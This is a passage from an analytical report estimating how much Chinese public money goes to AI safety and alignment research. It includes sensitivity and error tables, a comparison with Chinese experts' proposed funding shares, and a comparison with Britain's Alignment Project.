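| Broad, high | 58 billion | 5% | 1 | All | 2.9 billion |
| Narrow, low | 17.4 billion | 1% | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1 million |
| Narrow, middle | 32 billion | 2% | 0.5 | 5% | 16 million |
| Narrow, high | 58 billion | 5% | 1 | 10% | 290 million |

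The alignment share comes from comparing the two publication counts. Concordia AI's 216 papers are about a tenth of the 2,100 in ETO's set, and perhaps half of them concern alignment. ETO's definition is narrower than the one used here, so the true share that fits the broad definition could be somewhat higher.

The high broad case is hard to believe. It implies spending 1.4 million yuan per safety paper, more than twice the average AI grant, when one grant usually supports several papers. It also requires all three assumptions to be at their limits at once. The middle case gives about 150,000 yuan per paper, which is plausible for a mix of student projects and laboratory work.

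The two methods overlap enough to suggest a central range. The middle cases are 66 and 320 million yuan (about $10 million and $47 million) on the broad definition, and 3 and 16 million yuan (about $0.5 million and $2.4 million) on the narrow one. The lower end of each range is probably too low because the calls leave out laboratory operating money. A narrow figure in the hundreds of millions would require a large program that barely appears in civilian calls.

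### What moves the result most

The estimated total depends more on the definition used than on any measurement. Switching from the broad definition to the narrow one cuts the middle estimate by a factor of about 20 under either method, so two analysts could agree on every grant and still publish very different totals.

Under the broad definition, the estimated total depends most on the safety share. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption varies and the others stay at their middle values.

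| Assumption in the top-down estimate | Range tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of papers | 1% to 5% | 160 to 800 million yuan |
| Relative cost of safety research | 0.25 to 1 | 160 to 640 million |
| Public AI research spending | 17.4 to 58 billion yuan | 174 to 580 million |

The estimate from calls also depends most on this share. Raising it from 1 to 5 percent for ordinary NSFC grants raises the total from 52 to 106 million yuan, while the uncertainty about the megaproject moves the total only from 58 to 76 million. The share can be measured by searching NSFC project titles, as suggested earlier, which would replace the least reliable estimate in the table with data.

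Under the narrow definition, the estimate probably depends most on laboratory staffing, so a reliable count of the people working on alignment at Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences would improve it more than another ten call guides would.

### Sources of error

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimate from calls |
|---|---|
| Calls without sums | Too low |
| Unpublished or assigned projects | Too low |
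| Matching funds from public bodies | Too low |
| Joint funding by center and city | Too high if both budgets count |
| Free computing | Too low |
| Lower wages | None in yuan, but foreign comparisons understate the work done |
| Planned money that teams never receive or spend | Too high |
| Full awards for partly relevant projects | Too high |

The estimate leaves out the 2026 hallucination task, for which the sum is missing. If the task's three projects each received 14 million yuan, about the average for 2021 and 2022, they would add 21 million yuan a year over two years, almost a third of the middle case.

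Matching funds could affect the total even more. At the required two-to-one ratio, the 2021 privacy task would have had at least 51 million yuan in matching funds on top of an estimated 25 million from the central government. Treating all the matching funds as state money would triple the estimate of state funding for the project, but leaving them out entirely would probably make it too low.

The estimate from calls has a serious gap in local funding, because it covers only two cities and only part of what they fund. *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026) reports a central science budget of 426 billion yuan for 2026, up 10 percent, which implies about 388 billion for 2025. The 1.24 trillion yuan for 2025 must therefore include local government spending, which makes up more than two-thirds of that total.

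Adding local budgets to national ones can count joint projects twice. The NSFC's 2025 regional fund, which Guangzhou and Hangzhou co-finance, includes a Hangzhou topic on protecting private data that companies trade to build specialized large models. The fund's guide lists an average grant of 2.6 million yuan but not how much of it comes from the NSFC and how much from the city. If both reported the full amount, an analyst who added their budgets would count 5.2 million yuan.

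Computing is the hardest missing cost to estimate. A university team that borrows processors from a state laboratory or a city computing center may report only a small grant for an expensive experiment. The resulting undercount is probably larger for research that retrains models than for tests of finished ones.

Military funding could exceed all of this. Applying the middle case's combined factor of 1 percent to CSET's ceiling for 2018 gives 190 million yuan. This figure is too speculative to add to the total, because the ceiling depends on an assumption that CSET itself doubts and there is no evidence that the armed forces divide their research as civilian agencies do.

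### The shares that Chinese experts have proposed

Several prominent Chinese experts have proposed devoting a minimum share of AI funding or researchers to safety. Sixth Tone reported that Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, called in November 2023 for 10 percent of capital to go to safety. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who now runs an AI startup, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on it. Also in November 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined a global call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

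| Yardstick | Applied to 32 billion yuan of public AI research |
|---|---|
| Zhang, 10 percent | 3.2 billion yuan |
| Yao and Xue, one third | 10.7 billion |
| Broad estimate from the top, 1 percent | 320 million |
| Broad estimate from calls, 0.2 percent | 66 million |
| Narrow estimates, 0.01 to 0.05 percent | 3 to 16 million |

The table omits Lee's proposal because it concerns people, and a fifth of researchers could account for much less than a fifth of the money. Both his proposal and Zhang's covered AI resources in general, so they are not targets that the state agreed to meet. Public funding falls far short of the share Zhang proposed, even if content control is counted. The high estimate, which is unlikely, is 2.9 billion yuan out of 58 billion, or 5 percent.

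Some individual programs come closer to Zhang's target. If funds were split evenly within each program, the verification and shared driving tasks would receive 9 percent of the megaproject's 2020 budget. Safety directions would receive a quarter of the NSFC's data science and AI money, which exceeds the target. The overall share is low because such programs are rare and small compared with the rest of the state's AI funding.

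Zhang's proposal would affect companies most. China Banking News cites a forecast that China's leading technology and telecommunications companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Ten percent of that would be 49 billion yuan, although much of the investment is in data centers and similar equipment rather than research of any kind.

### Comparison with a British program

Britain's Alignment Project is a useful comparison for the narrow estimate because it funds research on systems that might act against human intentions. The government's July 2025 launch notice described a £15 million global fund. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That is over 80 percent more than announced, so planned budgets can underestimate spending as well as overestimate it.

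At about 9.6 yuan to the pound, £27 million is 259 million yuan. That is 16 times the higher of the two middle narrow estimates for China and about 80 times the lower.

Exchange rates exaggerate the gap in research because salaries and other local costs are lower in China. If research that costs one pound in Britain costs 5 yuan in China, as standard price comparisons roughly imply, the British awards would be equivalent to 135 million yuan, or about 8 to 40 times the Chinese estimates. This adjustment suits salaries much better than advanced chips, which a lower cost of living does not make cheaper. If half the award money went to salaries and other local costs and half to computing at world prices, the awards would be equivalent to about 197 million yuan.

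Individual grants differ much less in size. The British awards average roughly £450,000, or about 2.3 million yuan after the full price adjustment, within the NSFC's range of 2 to 3 million yuan for data science and AI projects. The larger difference is in the number of grants. Britain's program made more than 60 awards for alignment, while the NSFC call, if split evenly among its directions, would fund about one project in the direction that mentions alignment.

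The comparison overstates British state funding. The money comes from a coalition that includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Recipients can be outside Britain, and the awards may cover more than one year. The UK AI Security Institute also says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. If the British state supplied only a third of the money and the awards lasted two years, its contribution would be £4.5 million a year. That is about 43 million yuan at the exchange rate, or 23 million after the price adjustment, which is still more than either middle estimate for China, though one well-staffed Chinese laboratory could spend about as much.
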